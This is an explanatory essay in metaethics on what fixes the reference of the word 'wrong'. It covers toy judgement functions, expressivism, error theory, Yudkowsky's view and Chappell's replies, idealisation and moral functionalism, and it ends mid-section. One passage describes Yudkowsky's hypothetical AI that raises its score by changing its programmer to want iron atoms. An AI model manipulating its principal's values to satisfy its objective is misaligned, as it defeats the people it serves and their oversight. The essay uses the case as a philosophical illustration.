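# How to Identify the Judgement Function That Moral "Wrong" Refers To

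## What does it mean to say that "wrong" refers to a judgement function?

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral words such as "wrong" mean and whether they refer to anything in the world, rather than which acts are wrong. People usually call acts wrong without having a definition of the word, and each person has judged only a small number of cases. Yet they argue about cases nobody has encountered before as though there were a correct answer. If there is one, something must determine how the word applies beyond the cases that speakers have already judged.

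A judgement function is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. It takes a description of an act and its circumstances and returns either "wrong" or "not wrong". Many such functions agree with everything a given person has said so far but give different outputs for other cases. A candidate function is a judgement function that "wrong" might still refer to, and the problem is to say what, if anything, rules out all but one.

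### Three functions and four cases

Three invented functions can serve as examples. L returns "wrong" when an act leaves more people dead than some alternative open to the agent. M returns "wrong" when an act kills someone as a means, that is, when the killing is a step in the agent's plan. M* gives the same verdicts as M when fewer than 1,000 lives are at stake, and the same verdicts as L otherwise. None of them is plausible as a whole morality, since all three return "not wrong" for a lie that leads to no deaths, but their verdicts are easy to work out by hand.

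| Act | L | M | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a runaway trolley, so that one person dies as a side effect and five live | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Killing a relative for an inheritance | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Killing one person for organs that save five | not wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Killing one person as a means to save a million | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |

All three agree on the trolley and the inheritance, though for different reasons. Diverting the trolley leaves one person dead instead of five, so L returns "not wrong". M also returns "not wrong", since the death plays no part in the plan and the five would survive even if the side track were empty. L differs from M and M* on the organ case, and M differs from M* only on the case with a million lives at stake. The pattern also depends on which acts the table includes. If it had included standing by while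 the trolley kills five, L would have returned "wrong" and M "not wrong".

Now suppose that a woman called Ana has judged the trolley and the inheritance and nothing else. Her record of judgements, the finite list of cases she has judged with her verdict on each, has two entries, and L, M and M* all fit it. The record contains nothing about any other case, whereas each of the three functions covers acts that nobody has thought of. (Whether a longer record could ever leave a single candidate is the problem of underdetermination.)

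The function and the record are both distinct from the property that the function picks out. For M, that property is killing someone as a means. Whether an act has the property doesn't depend on how anyone describes the act. If a murderer persuades Ana that a death was an accident, M returns "not wrong" for the description she has, but the act is still a killing as a means.

Reference is the relation between a word and what it is about, and the extension of "wrong" is the set of acts to which it truly applies. Many philosophers and linguists treat predicates as referring to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the example of "is a Democrat", which refers to the function that returns "true" for members of the Democratic Party and "false" for everything else. Similarly, "is wrong" would refer to a function from acts to truth-values. But two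 different properties can share a function. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, the animals with hearts are assumed to be exactly the animals with kidneys. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" then refer to the same function, but a person can know that an animal has a heart and have no opinion about its kidneys. So the claim that "wrong" refers to M is best taken as shorthand for the claim that it refers to the property M detects or defines.

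It matters a great deal whether M detects wrongness or defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond. The stone is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be mistaken about that. Its being worth $1,000 does depend on what people think, since it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. If M detects wrongness, it is like a chemical test for carbon and may give false readings. An investigator who had worked out Ana's judgement function in full would know how she judges every case but would still have to ask how often she is right. If M defines wrongness, no such question remains, because an act's being wrong just consists in M's returning "wrong" for a true and complete description of it. Ana can then err only by misapplying M or by having the facts of the case wrong.

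There are positions in between. The same entry lists several ways in which goodness might depend on a person called Mary: a thing might be good if and only if Mary approves of it, or if she would approve of it in specified circumstances, or if it merits her approval. Mary cannot be mistaken about what is good if her actual approval decides the matter, but she can be if what counts is the approval she would give in better circumstances. If the thing has to merit her approval, a complete account of Mary's psychology would do little to settle whether it is good, because "merits" is itself an evaluative word.

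### What a word means and what makes it mean that

Someone who says that "wrong" refers to the property M marks out has made a claim about what the word means, but has not explained why it means that. An anthropologist can describe a distant community's table manners by listing which acts count as rude. She can also ask what about the community makes those its manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to separate a semantic theory, which assigns meanings to words, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts about people that give their words those meanings. When the meaning in question is what a word refers to, a metasemantic theory can more plainly be called a theory of reference-fixing.

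Such a theory has to answer two questions that Schroeter and Schroeter raise in *Metasemantics and Metaethics* about an imagined foreign evaluative predicate, "nuba". The first is what makes someone competent with the word. The second is what makes competent uses of it pick out one content, given that indefinitely many properties, some natural and some gerrymandered, apply to largely the same things. M* is a gerrymandered rival of this kind.

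They also put a constraint on any answer. If all competent speakers mean the same thing by a word, the explanation of what it refers to may draw only on facts that competence requires. A person can surely be competent with "wrong" and have no settled reaction to cases with a thousand lives at stake. Such reactions, even in people who have them, therefore could not be what makes the shared word refer to M rather than M*. Contextualists, who hold that the reference of a moral word shifts with the context of use, are less constrained because they can count a speaker's own reactions as part of the context.

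Terms also differ in whether their reference can change across possible situations. A rigid designator, in Saul Kripke's term, designates the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* illustrates this with Venus. "Hesperus" is a name for Venus, and "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus, as things are. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars. But when actual speakers talk about that situation, they still use "Hesperus" for Venus, regardless of how its inhabitants use words.

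"Wrong" could work in either way. Suppose that actual speakers judge by M, but that in another situation they had all grown up judging by L. If "wrong" rigidly designates the property that M marks out, killing one person for organs would have been wrong there too, whatever people there said. If "wrong" means something like "condemned by whichever function the locals use", it would not have been. According to the encyclopedia, general terms such as "tiger" and "red" raise complications that names do not. One complication here is that even if "wrong" rigidly designates a single property, its extension, the set of wrong acts, varies between situations because people do different things in them.

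### Expressivism and error theory

All of this assumes that a judgement of wrongness can be true or false, which philosophers call cognitivism. Expressivists reject this assumption, or accept it only in a weakened sense. They think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it. A. J. Ayer thought in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" does roughly what "Stealing money!!" does when said in a disapproving tone. Expressing disapproval in this way differs from saying "I disapprove of this", which is an ordinary true-or-false report about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares the difference to that between booing something and saying that one dislikes it. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, borrow a comparison from G. E. M. Anscombe to show how such an attitude differs from a belief.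 The attitude is like a shopper's list, which the contents of the trolley ought to match, while a belief is like the list of a detective following the shopper, which ought to match the contents of the trolley. Later expressivists have more elaborate accounts. For Allan Gibbard, very roughly, to judge an act wrong is to accept norms that make it rational for the agent to feel guilty and for others to resent the act. Expressivism explains why people who sincerely judge an act wrong are usually moved to avoid it, and why moral quarrels are so hard to end. Its best-known difficulty is the Frege–Geach problem. A person can assert "If stealing is wrong, then encouraging your brother to steal is wrong" without disapproving of stealing, and the sentence still makes perfect sense in an argument.

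Much of the question survives if expressivists are right, because a psychologist can still ask which function predicts when Ana will condemn an act. But the step from that function to the extension of the word changes. Michael Ridge, an expressivist, accepts talk of moral truth and of the extensions of moral predicates, and applies his expressivism to the question of what gives moral words their meaning. According to Alwood's review of Ridge's *Impassioned Belief*, Ridge also treats talk about a predicate's extension as normative, a matter of settling what to think. On such a view, anyone who says that the extension of "wrong" is the set of acts for which M returns "wrong" is taking a stand against killing people as a means, and a discovery about how speakers use the word cannot commit anyone to that stand.

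Error theorists are cognitivists who think that moral judgements aim at truth but that none of them is true. J. L. Mackie, who coined the name in 1977, argued that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to objective demands, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, and that the world contains no such demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral talk to talk of unicorns, which has a clear enough meaning even though there are no unicorns. Some error theorists think instead that moral concepts are too confused for moral claims to be even false, which is one reason to call the claims "untrue" rather than "false". Mackie's critics either deny that moral talk carries a commitment to objective demands, or accept that it does and see nothing strange in such demands.

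If Mackie is right, the extension of "wrong" is empty, and the only judgement function that never errs is the one that returns "not wrong" for every act, including torture. This doesn't make torture permissible, because an error theorist holds that it lacks the property of being permissible too. Fictionalists want to keep using moral language without believing it, somewhat as people talk within a story, and they would have to choose which function the story follows, with L, M and M* as candidates. Abolitionists would drop nearly all moral language. David Lewis suggested a softer verdict, that strictly speaking nothing deserves the name of value, but loosely speaking the name may go to "a claimant that deserves it imperfectly". He thought the choice between speaking strictly and speaking loosely was mainly a matter of temperament. If that is also true of "wrong", there may be no fact about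 whether M fails to be the referent or is an imperfect one.

### Which states of mind count as judgements of wrongness?

Ana disapproves of many things, so an investigator who wants a record of her judgements has to decide which of her states of mind belong in it. A sports fan who boos her team for playing badly has a negative attitude towards it, but need not disagree with someone who thinks the team morally blameless. The specification problem, as Björnsson and McPherson call it, is the task of separating genuine from merely apparent moral disagreement.

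Building on work by David Merli, they argue that simple definitions are either too loose or too strict. Defining a judgement of wrongness as mere disapproval would include the sports fan's attitude. Gibbard's definition, which appeals to guilt and resentment, excludes the fan, but it also excludes an imaginary society whose members respond to wrongs with contempt and shame. They use a word for criticism and deliberation much as English speakers use "wrong", and about much the same acts, so most people would translate it as "wrong" without hesitation. Widening the definition to cover any plan to punish would still exclude a society whose members respond to such acts by trying to prevent them, often just by explaining the consequences, and it seems that they could judge acts wrong too. Widening it further to any disdain or any wish to prevent an act would include attitudes that have nothing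 to do with morality. Cognitivists face the same problem when they define a judgement of wrongness by its content, because people still see moral disagreement when the content differs slightly.

Björnsson and McPherson's own proposal is to describe the clearest cases and allow others to count by resemblance. In the clearest cases the judge

- is averse to the act;
- accepts the verdict, as opposed to merely having a feeling that the act is wrong;
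- is ready to argue with people who judge otherwise;
- bases the verdict on intentional harm or the risk of it, or on a breach of boundaries that sustain cooperation;
- is disposed to social hostility, which runs from withholding small kindnesses to ostracism and violence.

Björnsson and McPherson conjecture that these features reinforce one another because judgements of wrongness serve to coordinate people's behaviour. A state that lacks one or two of the features can still be a judgement of wrongness, much as a car without a steering wheel is still a car. Björnsson and McPherson take from Philippa Foot the example of a man who thinks it fundamentally good to clasp one's hands three times a day, for no further reason, and they find it hard to believe that he is making a moral judgement. The judgements of people who condemn harm only to members of some elite are a borderline case. Björnsson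 and McPherson admit that their psychology is based largely on armchair reflection, but an investigator could use the list even if the conjecture about coordination were false.

She would need to be careful with the requirement about grounds, though. It builds some moral content into the test, so it would rule out a function that condemned acts for reasons unconnected with harm or cooperation before she had collected any data. It does not rule out L or M, because Björnsson and McPherson accept verdicts that respond only to consequences, or only to duties, as judgements of wrongness.

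The decisions are harder when a person shows some of the features but not others. Huckleberry Finn accepts that it is wrong to help a fugitive slave but helps Jim anyway, and Björnsson and McPherson note that it is tempting to say he intuitively grasped that it would be wrong to turn Jim in. Ana might be in the same position. When asked about the surgeon who kills one patient for organs that save five, she recoils and says she would never speak to the man again, but on reflection she concludes that he did nothing wrong. If we record her recoil as a verdict of "wrong", M and M* fit the record and L does not. If we record her considered statement instead, only L fits.

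## Is it the function in the speaker's own head?

Ana recoils from the surgeon and later decides that he did nothing wrong, and both reactions can naturally be seen as attempts to apply a standard she already has. On this view, when Ana says "wrong", the word refers to the judgement function that her own mind embodies, even though she cannot state the function and sometimes misapplies it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, developed a version of this view in a series of blog posts in summer 2008, and his readers, including some professional philosophers, disputed it at length in the comments. He wrote mostly about "right" and "should", but the account also covers "wrong" if the same function sorts acts into right and wrong.

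### Two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary, and his *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) explains why by comparing two calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each. The first computes the sum of 2 and 3, so 5 is the correct display and 6 is a malfunction. The second computes what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays, whether 6 or 900, is correct and it cannot make a mistake.

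In Yudkowsky's view, people who wonder what they should do are like the first calculator. If "What should I do?" meant "What will I decide to do?", every decision would be right as soon as somebody made it. He reached this view through a thought experiment about an AI that a programmer has tried to design to do what he wants. The AI scores the future by how strongly the programmer wants a thing and how much of it exists. Twenty units of something he weakly wants are worth 20 points, and thirty units of something he strongly wants are worth 60. The AI can therefore get a high score efficiently by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something plentiful and stable, such as iron atoms, and then making a lot of it. Hardly anyone who looks ahead to that future thinks it is good, although the programmer in it gets exactly what he wants. Ord's condition doesn't help here, because the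 altered programmer could know everything about iron and still want it.

Yudkowsky proposes instead that "I should X" means that X answers a particular question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues for about a thousand more items. The question, or at least its framework, is fixed. Moral arguments can change a person's values, and even what she accepts as a moral argument, but all of these changes develop from one starting point. She cannot state the question in full. A calculator can add without containing any description of addition that it could display, and Ana may be in much the same position. She uses her function every day but could give an investigator only a rough guess at what it is.

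A companion post, *The Meaning of Right* (2008), makes the point in terms of functions. The word "sexy" could stand for a function with two inputs, an admirer and a person admired, whose output depends on the admirer's taste, or for a function with one input and somebody's taste already built in. Yudkowsky takes "right" to be a one-input function. Let J(p, a) be the verdict that person p's standards yield on act a, and suppose Ana's standards amount to M. Then M(a) = J(Ana as she actually is, a). As long as Ana stays as she is, applying M gives the same verdicts as applying J to her current standards, but a drug could make the verdicts differ. Suppose someone slips her a pill that makes murder seem fine, and consider again the killing of a relative for an inheritance.

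| What settles whether the killing is wrong | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever Ana would judge at the time | wrong | not wrong |
| Whatever she would judge at the time if fully informed | wrong | not wrong |
| What M, her actual function, returns | wrong | wrong |

The second row assumes that the pill changes Ana's standards but not her beliefs, so more information would not undo its effect. Nothing changes in the third row because M does not take Ana's state of mind as an input. If she murdered someone after taking the pill, Yudkowsky would say that something other than morality was controlling her actions.

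Ord could amend his gloss to what the speaker would attempt if she were fully informed but otherwise as she actually is. That gives the right verdict about the pill, but it still differs from Yudkowsky's account over what the sentence is about. When Ana says that she should pull a child off the railway tracks, she seems to be talking about the child's survival, not predicting what she would do if she were fully informed. What she would choose if she knew more is good evidence of what she should do, but on Yudkowsky's account it doesn't determine what she should do.

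### What a mistake is

Yudkowsky explains how Ana could get M wrong even if it is in her own head. He starts with a rectangle of pebbles, with 19 along one side and 103 along the other. Someone who has seen only the sides can go home and work out that there are 1,957 pebbles, learning something new without looking at the world again. A person who sees a slave being whipped may likewise realize only later, in her armchair, that slavery is wrong.

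Suppose a hundred calculators work out 19 × 103, each with a 10% chance of error. About ninety display 1957, and one displays 1959 because a cosmic ray has hit a transistor. No single calculator is the standard of correctness, since any might be faulty. The displays are only evidence about the product, which would still be 1,957 if every calculator displayed 1959.

On this picture, human beings are error-prone devices that realise the same function, or similar ones. This explains why two people who think separately about an unfamiliar case often reach the same verdict, and it allows a whole society to be wrong. It also suggests consulting many people and going with the majority, but that works only if their errors are largely independent. A hundred calculators with the same design fault would all give the same wrong answer, and people who grew up in a slave-owning society similarly shared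 a fault in their moral judgement.

The analogy has a gap, because we can call 1959 an error only if we already take the device to be a multiplier. Yudkowsky accepts this. He points out that a calculator hit by a cosmic ray breaks no law of physics, and that "incorrect" means only that it has departed from somebody's model of it. For a calculator, that model comes from the designer's plans, but nobody drew up plans for Ana. When she clears the surgeon on reflection, an investigator could say that she is applying M badly or that she is applying L well. To choose between them, he needs an error model, an account of how her verdicts depart from the function she is trying to apply, and the analogy doesn't show where he could get one.

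### Bob, Sally and abortion

Richard Chappell, another philosopher, had a different objection, which was that this view leaves no room for moral disagreement. Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, so they disagree. But if Bob's word refers to the function in his own head, which Chappell calls morality_Bob, then what Bob said is true if and only if morality_Bob prohibits abortion. Suppose that it does, and that nobody disputes this. Then what Bob said is true. Sally's word refers to morality_Sally, and if that permits abortion, what she said is true as well. Neither has denied what the other said, just as two people don't contradict each other when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Since there obviously is moral disagreement, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was analysing something other than morality.

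Yudkowsky's answer, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), rejects the supposition. Two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be mistaken about it. Yudkowsky suspected that Chappell pictured morality_Bob as a list of verdicts that Bob can read off, whereas he meant a compact specification whose outputs take work to compute. One can describe a certain Turing machine, an idealised computer, in about ten seconds, yet it prints some 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts. So even if Bob knew the specification, he might not know its outputs, and he doesn't know the specification either.

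Bob could go wrong in several ways. He may falsely believe that foetuses are aware of the outside world, or he may have settled what he means by "person" while confused about consciousness. He may think that God's word determines what is wrong and that God has prohibited abortion. In the most interesting case, he was raised a Christian and no longer counts that upbringing as a reason, but it still changes his verdict when he weighs the considerations for and against. He then sincerely reports an effect of his upbringing as the output of his present standards.

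This shows that Bob can be mistaken about morality_Bob, but it doesn't explain how Sally can contradict him, since she can do that only if his function is also hers. So Yudkowsky also has to claim that people share a function, or come close. He imagines Bob and Sally as unusually sophisticated disputants. Each thinks that most people would agree with him or her after hearing the relevant facts and arguments, and they agree to proceed as if they are asking the same question until they have evidence that they aren't. Their functions need only be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. If the functions turn out to give irreconcilably different answers, Bob and Sally were both wrong to think that they disagreed.

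He contrasts them with two machines, one that only maximises paperclips and one that only maximises pencils. The machines behave differently, but he thinks they don't disagree, because there is no question they answer differently. He calls them just "different optimization processes". He considers this an extreme thing to say about another human being, and advises against saying it about people whose arguments one merely dislikes.

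Chappell replied in the comments that he had never denied that people can be wrong about their own commitments, but had stipulated a case in which Bob was not. He maintained that Bob and Sally still disagree in that case, even if one or both of them would never yield to rational argument. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody is entitled to treat the existence of moral disagreement as an irrefutable premise. Chappell answered that denying a datum can count against a view even if the datum isn't irrefutable. He explained the disagreement by saying that the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. On his account, Bob and Sally are both aiming at those standards, and either could miss them while knowing their own mind perfectly.

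Another commenter thought that this only moved the problem. A pencil maximiser could have a superhuman grasp of human ethics. If it still doesn't count as reasonable because it rejects Chappell's norms, then "reasonable" seems to have those norms built into it, and we need to explain what it refers to as much as we do for "wrong". Chappell answered that he was treating reasonableness as a primitive notion, not defining the word. He thought there were brute facts about it, such as that someone who systematically expects the future to be unlike the past is unreasonable, however consistent he is. This position is coherent, but it means that an investigator could map every detail of Ana's psychology without finding what her word "wrong" refers to, because brute facts about reasonableness are not facts about Ana.

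People who seem to have different judgement functions may in fact share one. In a discussion of the same post four years later, *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a commenter imagined that Bob is a family man and Sally a dedicated athlete. They may well agree that Bob should go to his sister's concert tonight and that Sally should exercise instead of helping to plan her brother's wedding. A single judgement function can return both verdicts because the agent's commitments are among its inputs. The commenter conceded that Bob and Sally would really disagree if they had different functions for justice, but said that a difference in what they most value wasn't enough to show that they did.

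### The psychopath and the pill

How well this reply to Chappell works therefore depends on how much people's judgement functions overlap. Yudkowsky hopes that they overlap a great deal among neurologically intact people, and he appeals to what he calls the psychological unity of humankind. Complex mental machinery depends on many genes working together, and in a sexually reproducing species a new gene is unlikely to spread if it depends on others that most of the population lacks. So people should have the same basic machinery. But their judgement functions could still differ, because the same machinery could produce M after one upbringing and L after another.

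*The Meaning of Right* raises the awkward case of psychopaths by describing three people who find a pie. All three will think of taking a third each, but if one is a psychopath, he may insist on having the whole pie. Yudkowsky says there may be nothing left to tell him except that fairness means a third each, whatever he thinks. In the later post, Yudkowsky tries to bring at least some psychopaths back into the common frame by including those who, fully informed, would choose to take a pill that made them stop being psychopaths. He adds that if he learned his own ability to care about others was neurologically damaged, he would take a pill to repair it.

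One commenter told Yudkowsky, "No, you wouldn't." He wants the repair because he already cares about other people, and someone who didn't care would have no such motive. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he valued humanity and would want to stay close to it. Another commenter observed that Yudkowsky's ability to believe in a personal creator was damaged compared with most people's, and asked whether he wanted a pill for that too. If being closer to the human norm were enough to make a change an improvement, he ought to want both pills. If it isn't enough, he must have some prior reason for valuing sympathy more than faith, and the pill test then assumes the standard it was supposed to reveal.

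The test can also be applied to ordinary people. A commenter asked whether those who would choose to become psychopaths belong to the psychopaths' frame. Someone else expected that many people would take that pill, at least if the social consequences were small. If so, either those people already have a different function, or willingness to take a pill doesn't show which function a person has.

Other readers doubted that all humans share one function. One of them asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure that moral disagreements come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, and complained that setting psychopaths aside looked like a no-true-Scotsman argument. Another accepted that human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, but replied that minds within that region still differ, and that small differences add up when a decision affects billions of lives. One reader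 argued more specifically that evolution had given people common reactions of disgust and approval, but only to situations that their ancestors regularly met. Abortion was probably not one of these. People accept it if they liken it to helping a fellow member of the tribe and condemn it if they liken it to infanticide, and the two groups may share nothing beneath those comparisons. If that is right, people will agree about killing a relative for an inheritance but disagree about unfamiliar cases, and L, M and M* differ mainly on unfamiliar cases.

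Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure at all. He suspected that people underestimate how much moral views will change and often mistake disputes about means for disputes about ends. He denied having claimed that everybody ends up in the same frame. Neither he nor his critics had data, though interviews and surveys can provide some.

### Which better conditions?

In the same rejoinder, Chappell also asked which empirical facts define morality_Bob. Suppose it is defined by what Bob would believe after hearing more facts and arguments. Bob might still be pig-headed enough to insist that abortion is wrong, even though this conflicts with other things he says, and perhaps nothing short of brain surgery would change his mind. Chappell wants to be able to say that such a person is mistaken. A procedure that corrected Bob's illogic could give that result, but it would need a standard of good reasoning that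 Bob doesn't follow.

Yudkowsky's brief answer is that a person's present values approximate those she would have if she knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. This is an idealisation, which replaces her actual judgements with those she would make under specified better conditions. Roderick Firth used the same device in 1952, when he proposed that moral statements are about the reactions of an ideal observer, someone who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake and no passions towards particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines values as all and only the things that we would be inclined to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis notes that this leaves open, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.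 His own view was that to value something is to want to want it, and that conditions are ideal when one has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium, offers a dispositional theory of rightness and suggests that such a theory should draw partly on a theory of value.

These theories would treat Bob and Sally differently. Firth's observer is the same whoever is speaking, so Bob and Sally are talking about one set of reactions and can contradict each other. But normal human beings differ, so two observers who meet his description might react differently. It also isn't clear why an imaginary person's reactions should fix what Bob's word refers to. For Lewis, the result depends largely on the answer to the fourth question. If "we" covers all of humanity, the theory works only if human dispositions converge. If it covers only people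 who are disposed as the speaker is, Chappell's objection applies again.

All of them also have to say which conditions are better, and reasonable choices can lead to different functions. In a toy model, Ana's aversion to killing a person as a means has a weight of 10, and each stranger whose life the killing saves has a weight of *w* on the other side. She condemns a killing that saves *n* strangers if *n* × *w* is less than 10. Ana has never felt much for people she can't see, so *w* is only 0.01. She also wrongly believes that transplants nearly always fail.

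If we correct only Ana's facts, she condemns killings that save fewer than 1,000 people and accepts those that save 1,000 or more, because 1,000 × 0.01 is 10. M* treats such killings the same way if we count the people saved as the lives at stake. If we also have her imagine each stranger's life until a single death among them moves her as much as the killing does, *w* rises to 10 and she accepts any killing that saves at least one person, as L does. Both versions of Ana condemn the murder for an inheritance, which saves nobody, and both accept one killing to save a million. But the surgeon who saves five has done wrong according to the first version (5 × 0.01 = 0.05) and not according to the second (5 × 10 = 50).

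Adding sympathy seems like an improvement if Ana's indifference to strangers is a failure of imagination, but like interference if it is simply part of her outlook. The instruction to add sympathy also leaves out who the sympathy is for. If the exercise also made the victim a thousand times more vivid, Ana's aversion would rise from 10 to 10,000, the threshold would return to 1,000 people, and the result would again be M*.

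Yudkowsky can reply that the right idealisation is whichever one Ana's own standards endorse, because on his account the function itself determines what counts as an argument. That is better than having a philosopher impose one, but her standards may endorse more than one. Suppose that Ana first hears a persuasive case for impartial sympathy, does the exercise, and is glad afterwards that she did. If she had first heard a persuasive warning that strong feelings distort judgement, she would have refused and been equally glad of that. Yudkowsky hedges here by identifying the ideal morality with the result of the extrapolation only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent. Where it isn't, Ana's head does not contain a single function for "wrong" to refer to.

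### Fixing the reference without entering the meaning

In a later discussion, Chappell restated Yudkowsky's view in the vocabulary of philosophy of language. On this restatement, "right" means, roughly, that an act promotes certain things such as survival and happiness. The word has that meaning because the speaker, suitably idealised, values those things, but this is a claim about how its reference is fixed and not part of what it means. Ana's values help fix what the word refers to, as brightness in the evening sky might have done for "Hesperus", but she isn't talking about her values when she uses it. "Wrong" likewise rigidly designates the property that M marks out, because M is her function.

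This is the most defensible form of the view. It gives the right verdict about the pill, and it doesn't turn "Killing him was wrong" into a remark about Ana's psychology. It also offers a reply to G. E. Moore, who argued that goodness can't be a natural property because, for any such property, it remains an open question whether things that have it are good. Yudkowsky says that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation, which the speaker can't put into words. Someone who can't see that two expressions refer to the same thing will find the question open, much as a child may wonder whether 19 × 103 really is 1,957.

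This answer runs into trouble once Ana takes the pill, because her mind then embodies a different function, K, which returns "not wrong" for murder. If the speaker's function fixes what her word refers to, her "wrong" now refers to the property that K marks out. So her statement "Murder isn't wrong" is true, and it doesn't contradict what she meant by "Murder is wrong" before the pill. The third row of the table gives the verdict in her old language, but she could now draw up an equally correct table in her new one. Lewis had considered a similar use of rigid designation for "value" and thought that it made the worry harder to express without removing it. Whether Ana has any reason to go by M rather than K is a separate question about which function to choose, not about what a word refers to.

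Chappell also objects that the view makes people infallible about fundamentals. Ana may not know what her basic standards are, but she can know without investigation that they are correct, because "correct" gets its reference from them. Yet people seem able to wonder whether their deepest values might be mistaken, even after all possible reflection. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that we know ourselves so poorly that we can still be wrong about plenty in practice. Chappell agrees that this allows for more error, but calls it an improvement only in degree. On his view, two people who knew every fact, including every logical consequence of their own standards, could still disagree about what is right, whereas on Yudkowsky's they could disagree only if their functions were the same.

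This result is acceptable to anyone who doubts that two such people would have anything left to disagree about. It is harder to accept for actual speakers if, as Schroeter and Schroeter hold, only what competence requires can explain a shared reference. Competence with "wrong" doesn't require having M in one's head. Bob and Sally are both competent with the word, and so is someone who judges by L. If their functions happen to coincide, a theory on which each speaker's own function fixes the referent gives them all the same one, but only by luck. If the functions differ over the surgeon, either they have been talking about different properties or something outside any one speaker's head must keep the word's reference constant between them.

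## Can shared beliefs or the causes of our usage fix the reference?

Bob and Sally can contradict each other about abortion if their word "wrong" gets its reference from something they share. This might be a body of beliefs about right and wrong, an idea Frank Jackson developed under the name moral functionalism in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) and in papers with Philip Pettit. It might instead be a property in the world that has shaped how Bob, Sally and everyone they learned from use the word. Richard Boyd proposed a theory of this kind in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Neither theory gives special authority to the function in Ana's head. If her standards amount to L but "wrong" refers to the property that M marks out, she is mistaken about the surgeon.

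### A definition from three platitudes

Functionalists about the mind hold that "pain" refers to whatever state plays a certain role, such as being caused by injury and causing people to wince. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) think that "wrong" likewise refers to whatever property plays the wrongness role in folk morality, ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong. They divide folk morality into three parts. Input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other, as in "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, as in "people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians".

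To turn these clauses into a definition, Jackson uses a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Here is a miniature version with two moral terms, "wrong" and "unjust", and three platitudes, or beliefs that nearly everyone is supposed to share:

1. Killing a relative for an inheritance is both wrong and unjust.
2. Some acts are wrong but not unjust, and some are unjust but not wrong.
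3. People tend to avoid acts that they believe to be wrong or unjust.

Now replace "wrong" with the variable X and "unjust" with the variable Y, and say that something fits:

*There are properties X and Y such that killing a relative for an inheritance has both; some acts have X but not Y, and some have Y but not X; and people tend to avoid acts that they believe to have X or Y.*

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the little theory. If T(X, Y) stands for everything after "such that", the definitions are:

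- an act is wrong if and only if there are an X and a Y such that T(X, Y) and the act has X;
- an act is unjust if and only if there are an X and a Y such that T(X, Y) and the act has Y.

Folk morality explains "wrong" partly through "unjust" and "unjust" partly through "wrong", but the definitions aren't circular, because they remove both words at once and contain only words people already understand, like "killing" and "avoid". Jackson holds that we can know without investigation that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role, but that we have to find out which property that is. The same would go for "wrong", so Ana could fully understand the word without knowing whether it refers to M's property.

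Jackson and Pettit's main argument for the theory is that it explains how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall, object that it implies punishing the innocent is not wrong in itself (an objection to its input clauses), that it requires the best act however great the sacrifice (internal role clauses), and that nobody could live by it (output clauses). If utilitarians could explain away all these objections, Jackson and Pettit think no further defence would be needed. A defender of L would likewise have to persuade people, on reflection, that the surgeon did nothing wrong.

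One objection is that the meaning of "wrong" seems to stay the same while people argue about punishing the innocent, whereas on this theory they seem to be arguing about part of its meaning. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meaning. Speakers intend to use the word as others do, but they can fail. Even if they all succeed in meaning the same thing by it, that doesn't settle what they mean.

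### Mature folk morality

Folk morality can't fix the reference of "wrong" as it stands, because people's beliefs about right and wrong conflict. For example, their first reactions to variations on the trolley problem often contradict each other. No properties can satisfy a contradictory theory, so a definition based on one would imply that nothing is wrong. Some widespread beliefs may not belong in the theory. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, warns against truisms that people readily assert but that do little to guide how they apply a word, often because they come from religion or popular philosophy. Bob's belief that God's word determines what is wrong might be one of these, if he judges cases in some other way.

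Jackson therefore bases the definition on mature folk morality, which is what folk morality will become after debate and critical reflection, or would become if people continued long enough and did not die out first. His model is John Rawls's procedure of adjusting general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. Jackson and Pettit would also let "wrong" refer to a property that comes near enough to playing the role the resulting theory gives it, even if the match is imperfect. Similarly, when physicists found that atoms could be split, people went on talking about atoms and dropped the requirement that they be indivisible.

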